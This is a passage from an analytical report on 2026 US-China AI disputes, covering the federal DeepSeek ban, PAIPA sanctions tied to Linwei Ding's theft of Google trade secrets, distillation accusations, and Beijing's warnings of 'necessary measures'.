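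The results are also old by the standards of AI. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only for capability and cost. On nine benchmarks, V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model then about eight months old. DeepSeek had reported results level with those of American models only about two months old. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's results and had committed to its tests in advance, so the gap does not suggest that DeepSeek falsified its figures. The gap shows how much the choice of tests can improve a model's apparent performance, which is a good reason to want outside tests of safety as well.

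One of the nine benchmarks covered cybersecurity. CAISI estimated that V4 Pro could solve 32% of the benchmark's 285 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The score measures how well a model can attack other systems, not how well it resists attack, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek has fixed the weaknesses of 2025. DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro in August, four months after the evaluation, and that version may behave differently.

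CAISI ran the test by loading V4 Pro's weights onto rented or government-controlled cloud processors instead of using DeepSeek's service.

A US government office therefore ran a DeepSeek model without depending on the company's servers, and so had control in the operator's sense. Three months later, the DHS order required civilian agencies to remove such models from their systems. CAISI is part of a civilian department, so unlike private researchers, it would presumably now need an exception to test whether DeepSeek's newer models are any harder to hijack.

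## The denial of trade secret theft

The Commerce Ministry was responding to a separate US measure, not the DeepSeek ban, when it denied that Chinese AI companies had stolen trade secrets. On 19 October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities under PAIPA over AI secrets that an engineer had taken from Google. DeepSeek is not one of the five, although Xinhua's English version merged the ministry's answers on the two measures. US agencies accuse DeepSeek of distillation, which may or may not count as theft.

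### The law and the five entities

PAIPA allows the US government to sanction foreign people and companies without a trial. It mainly covers those who have "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans, according to the State Department, quoted in ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). A trade secret is confidential information that is valuable because competitors do not have it and that its owner takes steps to protect. The theft must date from 5 January 2023 or later. It must also threaten American national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The law also covers anyone who gives such a theft significant support, and entities that a thief or supporter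 owns or controls.

The State Department used all of these grounds in October, as IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports.

| Entity | What it is | Ground for the sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Zhisuan Technology | A start-up that the former Google engineer Linwei Ding founded in 2023 | Knowingly engaged in or benefited from the theft |
| MiraclePlus (Qiji Chuangtan Beijing Investment Management) | A Beijing venture capital firm that runs a programme for start-ups | Gave financial or other support connected to the theft |
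| Qiji Chuangtan Phase I | A fund that MiraclePlus manages | Its link to MiraclePlus |
| Qiji Chuangtan Phase II | A fund that MiraclePlus manages | Its link to MiraclePlus |
| Qiji Chuangtan Zhiyuan | A company that Phase I wholly owns | Its link to MiraclePlus |

MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for an ownership stake. The State Department treated that investment as significant support for the theft. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) notes that this finding does not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google. The other three entities are on the list only because of who owns or controls them.

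PAIPA's text on GovInfo requires the president to choose at least five sanctions for an entity from the law's menu. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, lists exactly five for each of the two funds.

- The United States freezes the fund's property within its jurisdiction and forbids all transactions with the fund, except imports of goods.
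- American financial institutions may not lend it more than $10 million in any 12 months, with limited exceptions.
- It may not take part in foreign exchange transactions under American jurisdiction.
- Banks may not make transfers under American jurisdiction in which it has an interest.
- Americans may not buy significant amounts of its shares or debt.

The freeze is the most severe of these and overlaps with the others. Its practical effect depends on how much business the entities do with Americans. OFAC also lists the funds as Miracle Plus RMB Fund I and II, which suggests they hold Chinese currency and may have few American investors.

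The Treasury also issued a licence that gives people until 12:01 a.m. Eastern time on 19 January 2027 to end their dealings with MiraclePlus, the three linked entities and certain companies in which they own a majority. It does not cover Zhisuan, so anyone doing business with the start-up had to stop at once.

The ministry complained that Washington was stigmatising Chinese companies, but the US government first used PAIPA against a Russian network. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian national, his company Matrix and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). Matrix, also known as Operation Zero, trades in hacking tools.

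### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centres. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*.

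The files described how Google builds and runs the computers it uses to train AI. They covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its graphics-processor systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer, and a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Google had designed some of this hardware to gain an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and to depend less on Nvidia's chips, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

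While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young Chinese technology company around June 2022, and by early 2023 was founding Zhisuan and acting as its chief executive. Ding told potential investors that it was possible to build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Ding also applied to MiraclePlus's programme, citing experience with Google's internal systems, and presented Zhisuan at one of its conferences.

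In late 2023 Ding applied for a government "talent plan" in Shanghai, a scheme to attract skilled people to China. In the application, Ding promised to help China raise its computing infrastructure to an international level. That December, less than two weeks before resigning from Google, Ding downloaded the stolen files to a personal computer.

Ding had been copying files for about eight months before PAIPA's starting date of 5 January 2023. The last few months of uploads and the December download came after that date.

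### From the indictment to the appeals

Police arrested Ding in March 2024, and prosecutors accused him of stealing more than 500 confidential files, according to Nover's *Chinese national charged with stealing Google's trade secrets*. In February 2025, prosecutors expanded the case, sorting the secrets into seven categories and charging Ding with one count of trade secret theft and one count of economic espionage for each.

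Both charges require a theft, but economic espionage also requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused, ruling that the law does not require this, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors therefore did not need to show that Beijing had given Ding orders.

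On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial in San Francisco, a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The jurors deliberated for three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In February Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial, and Chhabria held a hearing in May, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*.

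Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions on 20 August and upheld the seven for theft. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give the secrets to anyone in the government. The evidence suggested only that, by late 2023, Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

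On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carries a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution for some or all of Google's losses. Reports of the fine differ. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives $25,000.

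The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to ABC News, and Ding has appealed the theft conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

### What the case proves about the five entities

The appeal over the espionage convictions will not decide whether the State Department's sanctions were justified. PAIPA covers foreign companies that took part in or benefited from a significant theft, and a company can do that without any connection to Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* makes the same distinction in the criminal case, noting that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government.

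The evidence against Zhisuan is strong. Its founder and chief executive stole the files while setting up the company and used the prospect of copying Google to attract investors. Zhisuan did not stand trial, but it would be hard to argue that the company knew nothing about what its chief executive had done.

Its lawyers would do better to argue about the word "significant". The State Department points to thousands of pages about technology that matters to American security and competitiveness. Chhabria's description of the theft as feeble and the short prison sentence suggest the theft was less serious, but the judge was describing how Ding went about it, not the value of what he took. Google's designs for a large AI supercomputer probably meet the test, even if Ding never built one.

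The case against MiraclePlus is weaker. Ding told the firm about working with Google's internal systems, but start-up founders often advertise their experience at a famous company. An engineer who leaves Google is allowed to use general skills elsewhere but not to take Google's confidential documents. A claim that someone could replicate Google's infrastructure could rest on either, and a careful investor would have asked which. The published findings do not show that MiraclePlus knew about the files. As IANS reports them, the word "knowingly" appears in the finding about Zhisuan but not in the one about MiraclePlus.

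### Whether Chinese AI grew without theft

The Commerce Ministry took up none of these points and credited the growth of Chinese AI to research, investment and open cooperation, not theft.

The ministry had made much the same argument on 27 July, after senior American officials threatened to sanction Chinese companies over distillation. As evidence, it wrote that Chinese companies release models at nearly the same time as the leading American ones, and that some Chinese models are ahead in certain abilities, such as front-end coding (writing the parts of a website or app that users see).

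The release dates prove little, because a company could keep up partly by copying. A lead in some ability is better evidence, since a company cannot copy an ability that its competitor's model lacks. But a lead shows only that the company did some work of its own, and it could still have taken the competitor's secrets.

The ministry defended a whole industry, but the State Department had accused five entities. Even if most companies in the industry developed their own technology, those five could still have stolen trade secrets.

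Ding's case is relevant mainly to Zhisuan, less to its investor, and hardly at all to the rest of China's AI industry. Published accounts of the trial do not suggest that Google's files reached DeepSeek, Alibaba or any other leading Chinese developer. The ministry is therefore right that this theft does not explain the industry's growth, but the State Department had not claimed that it did.

The ministry was wrong to call the theft "so-called". A jury found that Ding had stolen Google's trade secrets, and Judge Chhabria upheld that finding after re-examining the evidence. Chhabria had just thrown out the half of the case that implicated the Chinese government, which gave Beijing less reason to distrust an American court's ruling on Chinese technology. MLex quotes Chhabria as calling the case a rare trial in which prosecutors won a conviction without enough evidence on one element. The ministry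 could have quoted that ruling to show that an American court had found no proof linking the theft to the Chinese state. It could also have objected that the US froze an investor's property without publishing evidence that the investor knew of the theft.

### What American agencies accuse DeepSeek of

The accusation against DeepSeek concerns distillation. A developer sends a stronger model many prompts, such as mathematics problems, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer does not need to see the stronger model's weights, code or the computers it runs on.

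Ding copied internal documents that Google kept secret, whereas a developer that distils a model collects answers that the model's owner sends to its users. Ding's files could help a company build a supercomputer. Distillation can help a company that already has computers and a model improve that model more cheaply.

In their joint advisory of 8 September, the American agencies wrote that DeepSeek and the five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from leading American models since at least late 2024, as Bot Mutiny reports. Tokens are the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. The agencies called the extraction "malicious distillation" and wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it.

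These figures suggest an average of very roughly a thousand tokens per exchange, or several hundred words, about the length of a detailed answer. They cover all six companies together, so they do not show how much DeepSeek took. They also do not show how much the answers improved its models. A small set of very good answers can improve a model a lot, especially late in its training, even though a few billion tokens would be a small share of the trillions used to train a large model.

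The agencies were also cautious about the Chinese government's role. They claimed only that it was "likely" aware, not that it gave direction or support.

### Beijing's reply to the advisory

The Commerce Ministry answered on 9 September that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. But most of its reply defended distillation, and it did not say that the six companies had never distilled American models. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) gives the text in Chinese and English.

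It argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that it helps models learn efficiently and spreads the benefits of AI to poorer countries. This describes the technique correctly, and companies often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. But the American agencies object to Chinese companies distilling American models without permission, and it matters whose model is distilled even though the technique is neutral and common.

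The ministry also accused Washington of double standards, because American companies disclose in their own research reports that they distil Chinese models on a large scale. In July it had also said that nearly 200 American start-ups wanted to keep access to Chinese open-source models, and that some large multinationals considered distillation a widely used technique. By the ministry's own account, however, Chinese developers make their open-source models available to companies worldwide, including American ones. It is unfair to compare an American company that distils a model whose licence allows it with a Chinese company that distils a model whose owner forbids it.

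The ministry responded that the American terms are themselves unfair because some American AI companies abuse their strong position by putting broad geographic restrictions in their user agreements. It also complained that the advisory gives those terms official support. A Chinese developer excluded by such restrictions cannot buy lawful access at any price. That may be a reasonable complaint about competition, but thinking a supplier's terms are unfair does not give a company the right to ignore them.

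In its reply, China also accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect a few companies' monopoly on computing power and data. China offered to discuss the matter in the AI dialogue that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold.

### Why distillation may not be theft

The dispute is about what the developer takes through distillation and how. American companies can argue that some distillation is trade secret theft. They spend heavily to give their models abilities that competitors lack, and they try to prevent copying of those abilities. American trade secret law forbids obtaining a secret by "improper means", which include misrepresentation. If a Chinese company opened accounts under false names to collect a model's answers, an American developer could argue that the company had obtained the model's secret abilities by deception.

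There are also good arguments that learning from a model's answers is not theft. The model's owner sends the answers to customers, so they are hardly secret, and it keeps its weights, code and data. Under the same law, reverse engineering, which means working out how a product functions by studying it, is not an improper means. A developer that learns from a model's answers could argue that it is doing just that. Breaking a user agreement may be a breach of contract, but that does not automatically make it theft.

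How the developer got access could therefore decide a case. One company might pay for an account under its own name and train a model on the answers, against the terms of service. Another might create thousands of false accounts to get around a block, then use deceptive prompts to extract reasoning that the model's owner hides from users. An accusation of theft is much more plausible against the second company, because it used deception to take something the owner tried to keep secret. The figures in the advisory do not show which company DeepSeek resembles.

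Whether distillation counts as trade secret theft also matters for sanctions. PAIPA requires the theft of a trade secret, so the State Department could not use it against DeepSeek just because the company had broken an American firm's terms of service. In October the department applied the law to a case in which a jury had already found a conventional theft of documents, so those sanctions do not settle whether PAIPA covers distillation.

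Whether distillation is theft also matters for the ministry's argument. If it is theft and the advisory is correct, six Chinese AI companies, including the best known, have used stolen material, and the ministry cannot claim that the industry's growth has nothing to do with theft. If distillation is ordinary learning from a competitor's product, the claim may hold for those companies, though some of their progress would still depend partly on American research. The ministry's October answer, which ended with the warning of "necessary measures", did not mention distillation.

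## The warning of "all necessary measures"

The Commerce Ministry ended both of its answers on 20 October with a warning. Read literally, the warnings committed the ministry to respond to the sanctions unless Washington backed down, but did not commit it to respond to the DeepSeek ban.

### A threshold and a condition

The Chinese texts of the answer on DeepSeek and the answer on the sanctions differ in almost every part of the warning.

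| | DeepSeek ban | Trade-secret sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| What would bring a response | Any act that does substantive harm to China's interests (任何实质性损害中方利益的行为) | Washington's failure to correct its wrong practices as soon as possible (尽快纠正错误做法，否则) |
| The response | "All necessary measures" (一切必要措施) | "Necessary measures" in reply (必要措施予以回应) |
| Whose rights China would defend | Its own (自身) | Chinese companies' (中国企业) |

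For DeepSeek, the ministry set a level of harm that an American act must reach before China responds, but did not say that the ban had reached it. Earlier in the same answer, the ministry alleged serious harm (严重损害) to Chinese companies' lawful rights, but the warning concerns harm to China's own interests. The ministry could therefore believe that the ban hurts DeepSeek and still decide not to respond. The phrase "any act" also covers future American acts.

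The ministry's warning about the sanctions was conditional. The word 否则 ("otherwise") means that China would retaliate if Washington did nothing. This is the firmer of the two warnings, even though it lacks the word "all". But the ministry gave no deadline and did not explain what would count as a correction.

The ministry decides for itself what "all necessary measures" are, so its response could be one modest step. The phrase may alarm readers who know it from the United Nations, where the Security Council has used it to authorise military force, as it did over Libya in 2011, but it has no such meaning in the ministry's trade statements.

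The ministry had already issued this warning, almost word for word, in its statement of 27 July, when American officials were threatening to sanction Chinese companies over distillation. In October it added only a promise to follow events closely.

The Chinese edition of Global Times blurred the difference between the warnings on 22 October. Its report on both American measures opens with a demand from the DeepSeek answer, that Washington stop suppressing Chinese companies, and attaches the "otherwise" from the answer on the sanctions. Readers could easily conclude that Beijing had given Washington an ultimatum over DeepSeek.

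### What the ban costs DeepSeek

DeepSeek probably had very few federal users to lose. The order applies to 102 agencies, but no public disclosure indicates that any of them used DeepSeek in its working systems beforehand, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026). CAISI had run a DeepSeek model, but only to test it. Some agencies may have used DeepSeek unknowingly through vendors' products.

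Even an agency that used DeepSeek's models may have paid the company nothing. DeepSeek earns money when customers pay for its online service, but when a contractor downloads a model and runs it on a rented American server, the payment goes to the server's owner. The ban on downloaded models therefore costs DeepSeek little direct revenue.

DeepSeek could lose more if others followed the federal government's example. A software company that must keep DeepSeek out of its federal work might drop it from all its products, because maintaining two versions costs more. State governments and American allies might copy the order, although many of those most likely to do so had already restricted DeepSeek in early 2025.

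Private American customers are a much bigger market. Zhang (2026), in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, cites CNBC figures for OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Chinese models had accounted for more than 30% of the tokens US companies used there in every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46%. If the order deterred many of those customers, Chinese AI companies would lose real business. But the figures cover all Chinese models on a single platform, measure the amount of text processed rather than money spent, and predate any effect of the ban.

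The Chinese experts whom state media interviewed mostly predicted that the ban would hurt the United States.

- Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, told Zhang that the ban would substantially raise the cost of AI for federal agencies and their contractors. Ma saw it as part of a wider American effort to make Chinese models risky for American companies, alongside congressional investigations and limits on defence suppliers. But Ma expected little effect on the worldwide use of Chinese open-source models, because anyone can download them.
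- Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, said that similar restrictions had failed to stop Chinese technology from spreading and had damaged American innovation.
- Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's own research academy, told Global Times that the ban deprives American users of a choice and may force companies to use riskier tools.

If Ma and Xiang are right, the ban does China little harm and falls short of the ministry's threshold. Ma's forecast about costs is doubtful because no agency is known to have depended on DeepSeek. The forecast about worldwide use is more convincing because the order leaves the models online and the private market open.

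On the published evidence, the ban alone has not done substantive harm to China's interests. That could change if private customers left in large numbers, but no published figures show that they have. However, the ministry can define "substantive" as it likes, and might count the damage to the reputation of China's best-known AI company.

### China's means of retaliation

The ministry did not say which measures it had in mind. Three of the available instruments differ in whom they hit and how hard.

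- The unreliable entity list shuts foreign companies out of the Chinese market. The ministry put 11 US entities on it on 4 April 2025, which barred them from trading with China and from making new investments there, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026).
- The export control list cuts companies off from Chinese supplies. Exporters may not sell a listed company dual-use items, which are goods with both civilian and military uses. The ban also applies to people in other countries who pass on such items from China, as Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) explains.
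- The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 can reach individuals as well as companies. It allows the Chinese government to refuse visas, freeze property in China and forbid dealings with those who helped to make or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" (歧视性限制措施) against Chinese citizens or organisations. In principle, that could include the officials behind the DHS order.

The ministry called the DeepSeek ban a "discriminatory restrictive measure" (歧视性限制措施). It may have chosen the phrase to prepare for using the law, but the wording is weak evidence of that because it is common in official Chinese complaints. The law's article on countermeasures also refers to interference in China's internal affairs, which the ministry did not allege.

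The closest equivalent to the DHS order would be a ban on government purchases, which the Finance Ministry handles in China. Banning purchases of American chatbots would do little damage, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. To put real pressure on Washington, Beijing would have to restrict something American companies need, such as rare earths. That would endanger the trade truce over a US ban that does little harm to DeepSeek.

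### What followed earlier warnings

The Commerce Ministry does sometimes act quickly on such language. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment and blacklisted about 140 entities, most of them Chinese. The ministry promised "necessary measures" that day, and the next day it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and military equipment.

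Beijing took slightly longer to respond in June 2026, after the Pentagon added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and other large companies to its list of "Chinese military companies". By 13 June, it was accusing Washington of using national security as a cover for containing Chinese firms (Cai, 2026, *China accuses US of power abuse with expanded blacklist of Chinese firms*). The Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had ignored the leaders' consensus, stretched the concept of national security and abused state power, a protest that closely resembled its later answer on DeepSeek.

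Beijing retaliated on 22 June, the first working day after a public holiday. The Commerce Ministry put 10 American firms on the export control list, including drone makers and two rare-earth companies. The Finance Ministry barred government buyers from purchasing products from 46 American companies, including Lockheed Martin, as Tao and Qi (2026) report in *China adds 10 US firms to export control list*. The ministry exempted goods that American-funded companies make in China.

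The Commerce Ministry formally justified the export controls on grounds of national security and non-proliferation. In a separate statement, its spokesperson said the controls followed Washington's "wrongful" expansion of the Pentagon list. Several of the targets supply the military, so the security reason may have been genuine. But the ministry was also using a security law to answer a trade grievance, which is close to what it accuses Washington of doing.

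The warning of 27 July is worded most like the one on DeepSeek, but it is a less useful precedent because Washington had only threatened sanctions over distillation, and China had no measure to respond to yet. The ministry used the phrase "substantive harm" then to deter a future step, and it may have had the same purpose in October.

The exact wording therefore predicts little. In 2024 the milder phrase, without "all", came a day before a severe export ban. The US action that prompted the warning seems to be a better guide. In December 2024 and June 2026, US measures hit many Chinese companies at once, including some of the country's largest, and Beijing retaliated within about nine days of its protest. The DeepSeek order affects one company and a group of customers it barely served. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the ban was unlikely to provoke a major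 response.

### From the warnings to early December

Beijing passed up an easy opportunity to retaliate on 9 November. The ministry could have let its suspension of the measures against the 11 entities on the unreliable entity list expire, but it extended the suspension for two months from 10 November. Its spokesperson said this carried out the consensus from the eighth round of trade talks, according to Xinhua. On 13 November, officials from the two countries held the first meeting of the new Board of Trade by video.

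The next serious dispute was about chips. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries to train AI models on advanced American chips that they could not import. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this remote access, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. The rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China have 90 days to obtain an American licence, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

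This rule threatens Chinese AI developers far more than the DeepSeek order does, because they can survive without federal customers but need a great deal of computing power to train a leading model.

China's Foreign and Commerce Ministries both responded on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the rule economic coercion and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry went further, saying China would take "countermeasures" (反制措施) to protect its sovereignty, security and development interests if Washington insisted on going its own way.

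"Countermeasures" is more explicit than "necessary measures" because it can only mean a step against the other side, while a necessary measure might be no more than legal help for a Chinese company. In October the ministry also spoke of legitimate rights and interests and did not mention sovereignty. It evidently had stronger language available and chose not to use it about DeepSeek or the five sanctioned entities.

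Two days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The mood was warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump praised the Board of Trade and said he would ask Xi to do more for American farmers.

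The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Xi said the key was to take concrete action to implement their consensus, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Commerce Ministry had demanded the same of Washington in its response on DeepSeek, but Xi presented it as a task for both countries.

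George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy in Washington, told Ng that farm trade is much easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Chen thought the two governments might begin with an easy issue, to show results and build trust. On that view, neither had much reason to spend the meeting on a purchasing ban. Neither government announced any change to the ban.

It is unclear how far the AI dialogue progressed. Six days after Bessent announced its launch on 11 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described that month's talks as upcoming and noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent may have meant only that the forum existed, not that officials had met. There is no known report that the November round took place.

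As of 6 December 2026, there is no known Chinese countermeasure to the DeepSeek ban, the sanctions on the five entities or the chip rule, although the chip rule's 90-day licence period runs until about mid-February 2027. There is also no known change to the DHS order. The record for the first days of December is less complete than for November.

This inaction is consistent with the ministry's warning about DeepSeek, since the ministry never said that the ban had crossed its threshold. It fits less well with the warning about the sanctions. Washington is not known to have lifted them, and 47 days had passed since the ministry demanded a correction "as soon as possible". Either the ministry was still waiting, or it had decided that the truce mattered more.

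Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the suspension for the 11 American entities ends at about the same time. Beijing could then put pressure on Washington just by letting the suspension lapse. In June the ministry openly named the American action it was answering, so if it retaliates over DeepSeek or the five entities, it will probably say so.
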